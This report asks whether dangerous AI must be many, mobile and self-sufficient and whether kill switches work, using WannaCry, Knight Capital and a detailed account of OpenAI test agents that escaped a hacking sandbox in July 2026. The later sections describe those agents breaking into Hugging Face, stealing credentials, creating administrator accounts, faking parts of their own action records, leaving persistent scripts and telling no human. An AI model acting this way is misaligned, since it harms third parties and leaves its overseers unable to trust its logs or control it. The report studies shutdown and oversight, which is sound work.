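# Must Dangerous AI Be Many, Mobile and Self-Sufficient, and Would a Kill Switch Stop It?

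## What the claim says and what a kill switch has to do

A kill switch for artificial intelligence (AI) is any mechanism that lets people halt an AI system quickly. It may stop a single program or cut the power or network connection of a whole building. People are interested in kill switches because they worry about rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developer and operator and outside their control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and in 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about it, as Slate's *Why I’m Not Worried About A.I. Killing Everyone* (2023) recounts.

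Many people think the worry about dangerous AI is overblown, often for similar reasons. They say an AI is software with no hands, and that it depends on machines people own and electricity people generate. They argue that it could threaten society only if it existed in many copies, moved through the world and survived without human-run infrastructure, and that until then somebody can switch it off.

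The idea of controlling a machine by switching it off is about as old as the computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) argued that it is not unreasonable to call digital computers brains. He also considered machines that might come to think better than people do, and mentioned cutting their power at well-chosen moments to keep them subordinate. He took limited comfort from this, because he expected that people would still feel humbled as a species.

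### Models, agents and the machines they run on

The core of an AI system is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the numbers inside the function, often billions of them, which are called the model's weights. Anyone with a file of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Each running copy is called an instance.

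A hosted model runs only on machines that its developer or a contracted provider controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so copies can run on machines the developer does not control. Large models need specialised chips, usually many at once, and most of these chips are in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with heavy-duty power, cooling and network links.

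On its own, a model only produces output. It becomes an agent when somebody connects it to tools so that it can carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The program that connects them is called the harness. It sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model returns text that names an action, such as running a command or sending an email. The harness performs the action, adds the result to the record and repeats the process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how AI could cause a catastrophe, treats autonomy as a property of this whole arrangement, not of the model. The same model carries different risks when it answers single questions and when it runs in a loop with tools, memory and little supervision.

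### The argument in three premises

Set out in order, the reassurance goes like this:

1. Software cannot do grave harm unless it is many, mobile and self-sufficient.
2. AI is not yet all three.
3. Until it is, people can switch it off.

The conclusion is that advanced AI poses no grave danger for now. Writers who make this argument usually assert only part of it. Kyle Munkittrick gave a blunt version of the first two premises in Discover's *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence accelerates beyond human intelligence. "Singularity arguments rely upon the presumption that technology can work without humans," he wrote. "It can't." He allowed that an AI might disrupt communications networks, and supposed for the sake of argument that it could infect every other computer system. But he held that it would still have no access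 to physical reality, and advised readers not to worry until the economy runs on robot labour alone.

Slate's article draws a similar conclusion from history. The physicist Leo Szilard saw in 1939 that a fission bomb was possible, but he could not build one by himself. That took the Manhattan Project, with tens of thousands of people, billions of dollars and six years, and President Truman then decided how to use the bombs. A superintelligent AI with a design for a weapon would be in Szilard's position, but would find it harder to recruit helpers because it would have no friends and could not meet anyone in person. The article accepts that millions of copies of an AI could soon be working on programming, but argues that numbers and intelligence would not give them control of the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources. It recommends protecting power plants and factories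 from hacking and going slowly with humanoid robots and military drones, which makes premise (2) something people have to keep true.

The third premise is stated most clearly in Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an opinion article published after AI agents from the developer OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. It argues that AI depends on electricity, cooling, chips, networks and technicians, so if people interrupt the power or disconnect the network, the machine stops "in most scenarios". It does not describe the other scenarios. The article comes closest to stating the whole argument, because it also says that AI will depend on humanity for the foreseeable future. A critical essay, *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, summarizes the attitude as "Just turn the computer off, bro".

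Other reassuring arguments are about motive. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that AI never went through natural selection, has no survival instinct and so has no drive to dominate anyone. The three premises are about means, so we can assess them without settling what an AI system would aim at.

Premise (2) describes current AI, and such descriptions go out of date quickly. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* supported the premise by arguing that AI was far from being able to plan goals and subgoals, and that it lacked autonomous access to enough critical infrastructure. AI agents that break into companies have since weakened the first argument considerably, but the second may still be sound.

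Premise (2) also supports premise (3) less than it seems to, because premise (2) is only the claim that AI does not have all three properties at once. An AI system could run in thousands of copies on computers in several countries and still need people to keep the power stations going. Premise (2) would be true of that system, but the system would still be hard to switch off. Premise (3) therefore needs its own support. If premise (1) is false, the argument depends mostly on premise (3), because AI could then cause harm before it meets the three conditions, and the switch would be the only protection left.

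### What many, mobile and self-sufficient mean

An AI is "many" when it runs as multiple copies. This is ordinary, as a popular chatbot may run as thousands of instances that exchange no information. Coordinated instances share information and divide up a task. Copying makes a system harder to remove, and coordination can also let it do things that no single instance could.

Mobility covers both movement between machines and action in the physical world. Movement in the full sense is self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself, including its weights and harness, on another machine. An agent can do a great deal without replicating, by logging in to other machines over the network while its weights stay in one data centre. Ending the program in that data centre stops an agent that only logged in to other machines, but it doesn't stop a second copy running elsewhere.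 Physical action is a separate ability that requires robots, vehicles, laboratory equipment or people who carry out the system's requests.

Self-sufficiency has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, an AI system is independent of its operator and keeps running on rented or stolen computers even when the operator wants it to stop. In the strong sense, it is independent of all human labour. The term self-sufficient AI refers only to the strong sense, and means AI that controls enough physical infrastructure to maintain and expand itself without human labour. Forecasters disagree about when such AI could exist. A computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, is self-sufficient only in the weak sense, because it needs no operator but would not survive if people stopped maintaining computers. Munkittrick's economy of robot labour is a test for the strong sense,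 and an AI system could fail that test even though its operator had already lost control of it.

### Four levels of danger

The plausibility of premise (1) depends on what "grave harm" means. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the claim that AI could cause severe disruption is more modest, and needs less evidence, than the claim that it could cause human extinction. The table separates four levels of harm and gives one invented example of each.

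| Level | Meaning | Example | Conditions the example needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Deaths, injuries or heavy losses that leave the wider society working | One agent with a hospital's passwords deletes its patient records | None of the three |
| Societal catastrophe | Essential services fail, or people die, on a national or global scale | The same faulty model runs in most banks and power companies, and fails in all of them in one week | Many |
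| Lasting loss of human control | People survive but permanently lose real influence over the future, with no realistic way to regain it | Governments and firms hand over one function after another until nobody can run them without AI | Many; people still do the physical work |
| Human extinction | No human being is left alive | An AI system kills everyone and keeps its own power stations and chip factories going afterwards | All three, with self-sufficiency in the strong sense |

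The last two levels follow the definitions of Sienicki and Sienicki, who call the loss of control "permanent human disempowerment" and note that it could happen without an acute disaster, even amid material prosperity. They also count irreversible collapse of civilisation as an endpoint, which this report treats as the most severe form of societal catastrophe.

At the lowest level, there is little reason to accept premise (1), and some who offer the reassurance concede this. Live Science's article warns that AI-enabled cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and energy networks could do extraordinary financial damage "without being existential". Its reassurance is about extinction, which is different from claiming that AI is not dangerous.

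At the highest level, extinction, the premise is much stronger. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and many of them depend little on the internet, so an argument for extinction has to explain why nobody would adapt or survive. Even there, the need for self-sufficiency rests on an unstated assumption that the AI has to outlast people. Munkittrick argues that self-preservation should be a basic feature of any real general intelligence, and according to the Live Science article, a true intelligence might see that destroying its own industrial support would be self-defeating. Both arguments assume a system that understands its situation and acts on that understanding. But the article's main concern is incomplete intelligences with narrow objectives and access to critical infrastructure, which might do harm because they know no better. It is therefore not obvious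 that an AI must be self-sufficient to destroy humanity, unless it is also to replace it.

### Where a stop can act

The narrowest way to stop an AI system is to end a single process, the program running on a particular machine. An operator can do this in seconds, but other copies keep running, and the software that manages a data centre often restarts a failed program automatically. Engineers design services this way so that they survive the loss of any one machine, but it also makes them harder to shut down deliberately.

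People can also leave the program running but revoke its credentials (the passwords, keys and accounts through which it acts) and block its network access. The agent can then still produce text but can do little with it. This method fails for any account the defenders do not know about.

The provider of a hosted model can stop the service, and every agent that depends on it then loses its model at the same moment, wherever the agent's harness runs. This is probably the most convenient kill switch, but it does not exist for an open-weight model or for stolen weights on someone else's chips.

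If software controls fail, the owner of a data centre, or a government with authority over it, can cut the building's power, cooling or network links. A chip can't run a program without electricity, but a shutdown also stops unrelated work in the building, and the building may be in another country.

Shutting down the internet or the power grid, rather than just a data centre, could reach copies that nobody has located, at least until a network or a generator comes back. It would also disrupt hospitals, payments, food distribution and the communications people need to coordinate the shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki describe that kind of feedback in infrastructure failures generally, where broken communications delay repairs and so prolong the breakdown.

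### The steps of a shutdown

Premise (3) rests on what Sienicki and Sienicki call the "shutdown assumption", that people can identify dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They accept that this often holds, particularly for a system with clear boundaries and well-tested procedures. They outline an intervention as detect, understand, decide and intervene. In more detail, a complete shutdown involves seven steps.

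1. Notice the danger. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in real use. A system may gain power too fast for anyone to react, or so gradually that no single day gives cause for alarm.
2. Identify the system. Several models, programs and people may contribute to one harmful process, and each of them may be working as designed.
3. Find every copy. Redundancy multiplies the places to search, and a system that replicates can add new ones during the search.
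4. Decide. Somebody with authority has to accept the cost of stopping, often before the danger is certain. An organisation that has let its manual procedures lapse may keep the legal right to switch a system off and have no workable way to live without it. The people whose income or comfort depends on the system have reason to object.
5. Execute. The switch has to work, on every copy and in every jurisdiction, even if the system shows shutdown resistance, meaning behaviour that prevents or delays its being switched off.
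6. Keep it off. A backup, an overlooked copy or a person who wants the system back can undo the work.
7. Deal with effects already set going. A program that an agent installed on other people's computers keeps running after the agent has gone, and a payment it ordered still goes through.

Not every stop has to pass through all seven in order. Automated limits can act on a warning signal before anyone understands it, and some safeguards block a hazardous action without first detecting a specific danger. Sienicki and Sienicki write the capacity to intervene as C = f(L, O, A, I, D, B), where L is the ability to locate the process, O is how observable its behaviour is, A is the availability of effective authority, I is the ability to isolate components, D is the dependence of important functions on the system, and B is the independent fallback capacity. They put no numbers to the formula and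 specify no form for f, so it works as a checklist. B is still useful because it separates spare capacity that is independent of the AI, which makes a shutdown bearable, from spare instances of the AI, which make it harder.

The reassurance relies most on AI's dependence on power and machines that humans run. This dependence mainly helps with carrying out a shutdown, because it gives people a supply to cut. It does not help anyone notice the danger or trace the copies, and it can make the decision to shut down harder, because everyone else relies on the same supply.

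## WannaCry and Knight Capital: large harm from simple software

Two programs much simpler than any current AI model give a first test of premise (1), that software cannot do grave harm unless it is many, mobile and self-sufficient. In May 2017, WannaCry locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers around the world. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Neither program could learn or plan. People stopped WannaCry by accident, and they stopped Knight's program too late to prevent most of the loss.

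### How WannaCry spread and what it did to hospitals

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. It was also a worm. An infected computer searched its own network and random internet addresses for other computers with a particular flaw in Windows file sharing, then copied the program to them and started it there, without anyone having to open an attachment. According to Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos, a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen and leaked the technique for exploiting the flaw, which allegedly came from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch, an update that closes the flaw, two months before the attack, but the victims had not installed it.

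The attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which examined the damage to the National Health Service (NHS) in England. WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, and at 595 family doctors' practices. Staff could not open patient records or send test results, and WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment. Five trusts had to send emergency patients to other hospitals. NHS England estimated that the NHS cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and it identified at least 139 patients who lost an urgent appointment for possible cancer.

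NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, but the NHS did not systematically collect data on how far care was disrupted, so some harm may have gone unreported.

Another 46 trusts had no reported infection but suffered disruption, partly because of their own precautions. Without timely central advice, some shut down email and other systems on their own initiative and went back to pen and paper. Losing email also cut them off from the national bodies that were trying to advise them, so staff coordinated over WhatsApp. The shutdowns were a crude kill switch that probably protected some trusts but also disrupted their work.

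### The accidental kill switch

Each time WannaCry started on a computer, it tried to contact one long, meaningless web address that was initially unregistered. The program exited if the attempt succeeded and went ahead with the attack otherwise, so it stopped locking new computers once the address began to respond.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, found the address on the day of the attack. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) recounts that after returning home at about 2:30 pm, he obtained a copy of the program, saw that it contacted an unregistered address, and registered that address. He did this routinely, because owning such an address lets researchers count infected machines. TechCentral reported that the registration cost him £8.50. He did not yet know that he had stopped anything. At about 6:23 pm he asked a colleague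 to check the code, and the colleague mistakenly concluded that the registration had set off the encryption. Hutchins then ran the program himself and found that it encrypted his test files when the address was blocked but not when it was reachable.

WannaCry's creators may not have intended a kill switch. Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers study hostile programs in sealed test environments, some of which answer every request for a web address, even one that does not exist. An answer from an unregistered address would therefore be a sign that the program was being studied. Once Hutchins registered the address, every copy that could reach it got an answer.

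The people in charge of the response also played no part in stopping the attack. NHS England's emergency team heard of it at 1:06 pm, declared a major incident at 4 pm and took over coordination at 6:45 pm, by which time the address was already live. Hutchins executed the stop before anyone had completed the shutdown steps of identifying the program and deciding what to do about it.

### What the switch stopped and what it left behind

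The switch prevented a great deal of damage. Kryptos Logic, the security firm that employed Hutchins, estimates in *WannaCry* (2017) that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand computers before the switch was activated and reached another two to three million afterwards without locking them. These figures are rough, since many computers can share one internet address, and they come from the company that ran the switch.

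The kill switch did not unlock any files. Two hospitals were still diverting emergency patients on 16 May, four days later, and NHS England did not close the incident until 19 May. The Department of Health's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) put the cost to the NHS at about £92 million, of which £72 million was for IT work after the attack. The department called this an approximate estimate, but it suggests that most of the cost came after the switch had worked.

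Somebody also had to keep the switch running. Attackers repeatedly flooded the server behind the address with junk traffic, and Kryptos Logic warned that the worm could have resumed its damage if the server had failed. The switch protected only computers that could reach the address, so the security monitoring service DShield told organisations not to block it, although blocking an address that hostile software contacts is normally a sensible precaution.

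New versions appeared within days. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes one from 15 May that checked a different address, and the firm stopped it by registering that address too. Other versions had no working switch. Mackenzie counted 5.1 million infection attempts blocked by Sophos software in the last three months of 2018, involving 12,481 versions of the file. He obtained 2,725 of them, and every one bypassed the switch.

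Those versions did little visible damage because a mistake had left the part that should have locked files corrupt in all 2,725. Someone had apparently edited the finished program by hand instead of rebuilding it from its source code. A Sophos researcher told SearchSecurity that nothing prevented an attacker from making them harmful again. The original was also still around. Mackenzie cites Jamie Hankins, who ran the switch with Hutchins, as saying that it prevented about 60 million activations in June 2019 alone.

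### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The program that was losing Knight Capital's money ran on the firm's own servers, and Knight's own technicians maintained it, so nobody at the firm had to search the world for copies. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

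The program was an order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

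In July 2012 a Knight technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

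Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30 am. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff could see that something was wrong because a very large position was building up in one of the firm's accounts. That account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the orders. The monitoring tool did not display the limits, raised no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but none for the router.

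Technicians then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which left the old code on those servers too, and more customer orders set off Power Peg. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router would also have interrupted legitimate business, as it handled about 1% of all trading in listed American shares. This may have made staff hesitate, although the SEC did not give it as a reason.

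Physical access helped little for most of the 45 minutes. The staff could have disconnected the router at any time, but they did not know which component was at fault, and nobody had told them to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards.

### What a minute of delay costs

Dividing the loss by the time gives an average cost of delay:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute, or about $170,000 per second.

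At that rate, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The full loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The $12 million fine equaled about 70 seconds of losses at the average rate.

The average can mislead because the attempted repair spread the fault to more servers, so later minutes may have cost more than earlier ones. Some of the loss also came after the program stopped. When the orders ended, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost the money on those positions, so disconnecting the router only stopped them from growing.

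A simple limit would have worked much faster than a person. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million per second. If they grew evenly, they passed the account's $2 million limit within the first second.

Each hour of delay in stopping a worm is likely to do more harm than the last, because every newly infected computer starts scanning for others. The spread slows only when the worm runs short of vulnerable machines or people intervene. This fits the pattern in England, where 29 of the 34 trusts that WannaCry locked out were in two regions. NHS England explained that the worm reached those regions early in the day, before the kill switch was active. A further 21 trusts had computers that contacted the kill switch's address but weren't locked. Some of these may have been infected after the switch came on, in which case being infected a few hours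 later meant they had to clean up their computers but didn't lose access to their records.

### How the two cases score

| | WannaCry | Knight's order router |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Yes, hundreds of thousands of copies | No. The fault began on one server and could reach eight at most |
| Mobile | Yes, between computers. It took no physical action | No. It stayed on Knight's servers |
| Self-sufficient | Only in the weak sense. People ran all its computers and networks | No |
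| Level of danger | Serious harm | Serious harm |
| Effect of the stop | Prevented new locking, but left locked files and infected machines | Ended the orders, but left billions of dollars in unwanted positions |

Knight is a clearer counterexample to premise (1) than WannaCry because its program met none of the three conditions. WannaCry shows only that software can do serious harm without being self-sufficient in the strong sense. Knight's program did not need to spread because the firm had already connected it directly to the stock market and let it commit the firm's money. Such access can substitute for all three conditions, and companies routinely give it to software.

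The two cases do not refute premise (1) for societal catastrophe and extinction, because neither program adapted to its opponents. Every copy of the original WannaCry kept checking the same address after Hutchins registered it, and a person had to make a version that did not. Knight's program did nothing to avoid being disconnected. An AI agent can try another method when one fails, and trained agents have since attacked real systems, but these cases do not show how much worse an adaptive program would be.

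The sceptic replies that society recovered from both. The NHS kept emergency care going throughout, and the Department of Health assumed in its estimate that the attack disrupted about 1% of care for one week. Knight's parent company merged with a competitor in 2013. ICO's *NHS cyber attack* quotes Amyas Morse, the head of the NAO, who called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic IT security could have prevented.

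This is a good reply to anyone who treats either case as a small-scale model of extinction. It is less reassuring about societal catastrophe, because the recovery from WannaCry depended on conditions that might not hold next time. Microsoft had already written the patch. The attack came on a Friday, when most family doctors were about to close for the weekend. Unaffected hospitals could take the diverted patients, and the national NHS systems had escaped infection. People also had days to repair the damage, and the original program did not change during that time.

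## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Unlike WannaCry and Knight's order router, these agents could change their methods when something got in their way. They belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI found out that its agents were probably responsible.

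Three accounts cover most of what happened. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day, after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, though OpenAI could remove confidential details from the text. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour up to 13 July but not OpenAI's response, so information about the shutdown comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

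### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can hack. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems. It also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the models' full hacking ability.

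About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with its filters on.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed were among these 198. Agents stuck on such tasks started looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them discovered they could leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied them with software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 joined this message board. By 13 July they had sent over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR. They divided up work, passed on notes when their time was running out and developed rules for vetoing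 each other's plans. One coordinating agent issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from using these flags because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had never built that check. METR believes the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

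The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this mistake. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and hoped to find clues in data stored on Hugging Face, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for the answers themselves. On either account, the agents attacked the company to pass a test, not because they had anything against it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, METR's analysis found that about 60% were mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. These figures are uncertain because METR had too much text to read by hand and delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

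### Inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face login credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal information, and that afternoon they ran their own commands there for the first time. About 700 agents eventually took part, including more than 90% of those that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

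In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters, the groups of linked computers that run its services. They copied private data, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also installed a program that checked for new instructions every five seconds. During the attack, they used a computing environment rented by a customer of another company, Modal, and somebody's account on a storage service.

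The damage fell short of serious harm, the lowest of the four levels of danger. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, but was still checking whether the attackers had reached customer data. The company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

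The attack could have done more damage. One agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. According to METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, the agent held back because of the ethical risks. It still went on using stolen credentials. The damage in that instance stayed small because of a choice by the agent that Hugging Face had no way to predict.

### Many, partly mobile and not self-sufficient

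There were many agents, and unlike WannaCry's copies, they were coordinated. METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a very long time. Some experiments were possible only because individual agents volunteered to risk their own runs so that the others could learn from the result. But their numbers also made them easier to notice. In early July their traffic overloaded the software server and caused an outage, and OpenAI's investigation uncovered an earlier break-in.

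The agents were mobile only in the weaker sense. They logged in to other companies' machines and ran commands there, while the models kept running on OpenAI's computers. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any agent copied its weights elsewhere, so this was not self-replication.

The agents were not self-sufficient in either sense. They depended on OpenAI for chips and electricity throughout, and they stopped when OpenAI ended their runs. The incident is a favourable case for premise (3), the claim that people can switch AI off, because a single company controlled every machine the models ran on and employed the people who had built them.

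### How the shutdown went

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to ExploitGym agents. The on-call team advises that the test can continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the software server, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
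| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 and begins stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the link public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model's family, then finds and shuts down one more version |

OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble well before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The alert of 27 June led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the software server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Unlike Knight Capital's staff, who had generally not read their warning emails, OpenAI's staff read the alert and traced it to the right test, but they let the test continue.

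OpenAI had another chance to intervene after the outage. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the software server, and OpenAI took it offline. It rebuilt the server with new restrictions, which wiped the old messages. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents had been communicating with each other, or why this mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet just after midnight that night. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

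OpenAI's list of key events then shows no new alert until 19 July, more than eight days after the agents first obtained internal information from Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face itself detected the attack, with the help of AI models that sort through its security data. The agents warned nobody. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six in which an agent considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, and none in which an agent tried to.

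In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, an agent had also successfully faked part of the record of its own actions. These were small tests meant to fool the scorer, with little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but they are hard to reconcile, and a developer that relies on such records to notice danger needs to know which is right.

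#### Finding out who was responsible

Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. It closed the flaws, revoked the stolen credentials and locked the agents out, which amounts to a kill switch on the victim's side. When it gave records of the attack to other companies' commercial models to reconstruct what had happened, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

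OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert two days later concerned a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's systems. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies might well have made the connection without the second attack, but it would probably have taken longer. The public learned who was responsible five days after the first disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

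#### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI began stopping the test 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert of 19 July. In the meantime, at 14:43, the agents took credentials that let them read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began shutting the test down, an agent captured the flag in its assigned task.

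OpenAI has since set a rule for alerts from the system that reads its models' reasoning. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes, and if they cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30, they are expected to pause the activity. If this rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, staff would have paused the activity by about 13:03, before the agents took the credentials. OpenAI also says the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face if it had been running in July. OpenAI makes this claim with hindsight and has expanded the system since, but the claim is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing.

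#### Did switching them off work?

Shutdown worked, though OpenAI had to do much of it piece by piece. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six programs the agents had set up, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By the end of that day, nobody could start ExploitGym. In August, OpenAI was still building a tool that could quickly halt every test of a given kind across the company.

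The largest stop happened earlier, and nobody has explained it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR thinks something outside the agents stopped them, because they had not discussed running out of time. The accident resembles the one that stopped WannaCry, but it was less effective. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents were still downloading Hugging Face's source code almost a day later.

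When Hugging Face finally cut them off, the agents whose reasoning METR quotes did little in response. One misread the error message as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another considered creating a new login to replace an expired one, but also waited.

Finding every copy took longer than stopping the ones OpenAI knew about. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down. Six days later they found another checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training, still running with little traffic. OpenAI had strong reason to look and had to search only computers it controlled.

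The effects also outlasted the agents. Some agents had set up scripts that would send information to the message board after their own runs ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the agents that had stolen the keys would not have prevented this, because other agents could still read the keys and code left behind.

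Carrying out the stop was therefore fairly quick, and the delay came before it. OpenAI reached a lasting halt 22 days after the alert of 27 June. For much of that time it had enough information to justify a halt, but it lacked clear rules about who should decide and what counted as a reason to stop. Access to the power supply would not have helped with either problem. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes fixed triggers for raising an alarm and clearer authority to pause or end a test.

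### What OpenAI paused afterwards

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using and began replacing the encryption keys. When METR's investigators arrived at the end of the month, they could not run the model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either.

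OpenAI's August report gave no general restart date for the tests. ExploitGym stayed off after the first wave of shutdowns, and even less risky cyber tests did not restart automatically. OpenAI was approving the return of models one workload at a time, with limited network access and extra monitoring and review.

The pause did not extend to GPT-5.6 Sol as a product. OpenAI reports no effect on the availability of its products, and METR was using the model for its analysis in August. Only a small number of OpenAI staff had used the research model, so no customers lost a service, and the company gave up research time instead of revenue. This made the decision to stop much easier than it would be for a developer that had to withdraw its main product on equally uncertain evidence.

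### The case for calm

Fortune (2026) gave a reassuring account of the incident in late July, saying that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, The Record reported.

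The part about malice is accurate, but the part about ignorance is not, because METR later found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and carried on, explaining "task impossible, peers doing it". A few showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request access to a dataset, then dropped the idea after a third agent vetoed it as manipulation. METR found that such scruples rarely changed what the agents did.

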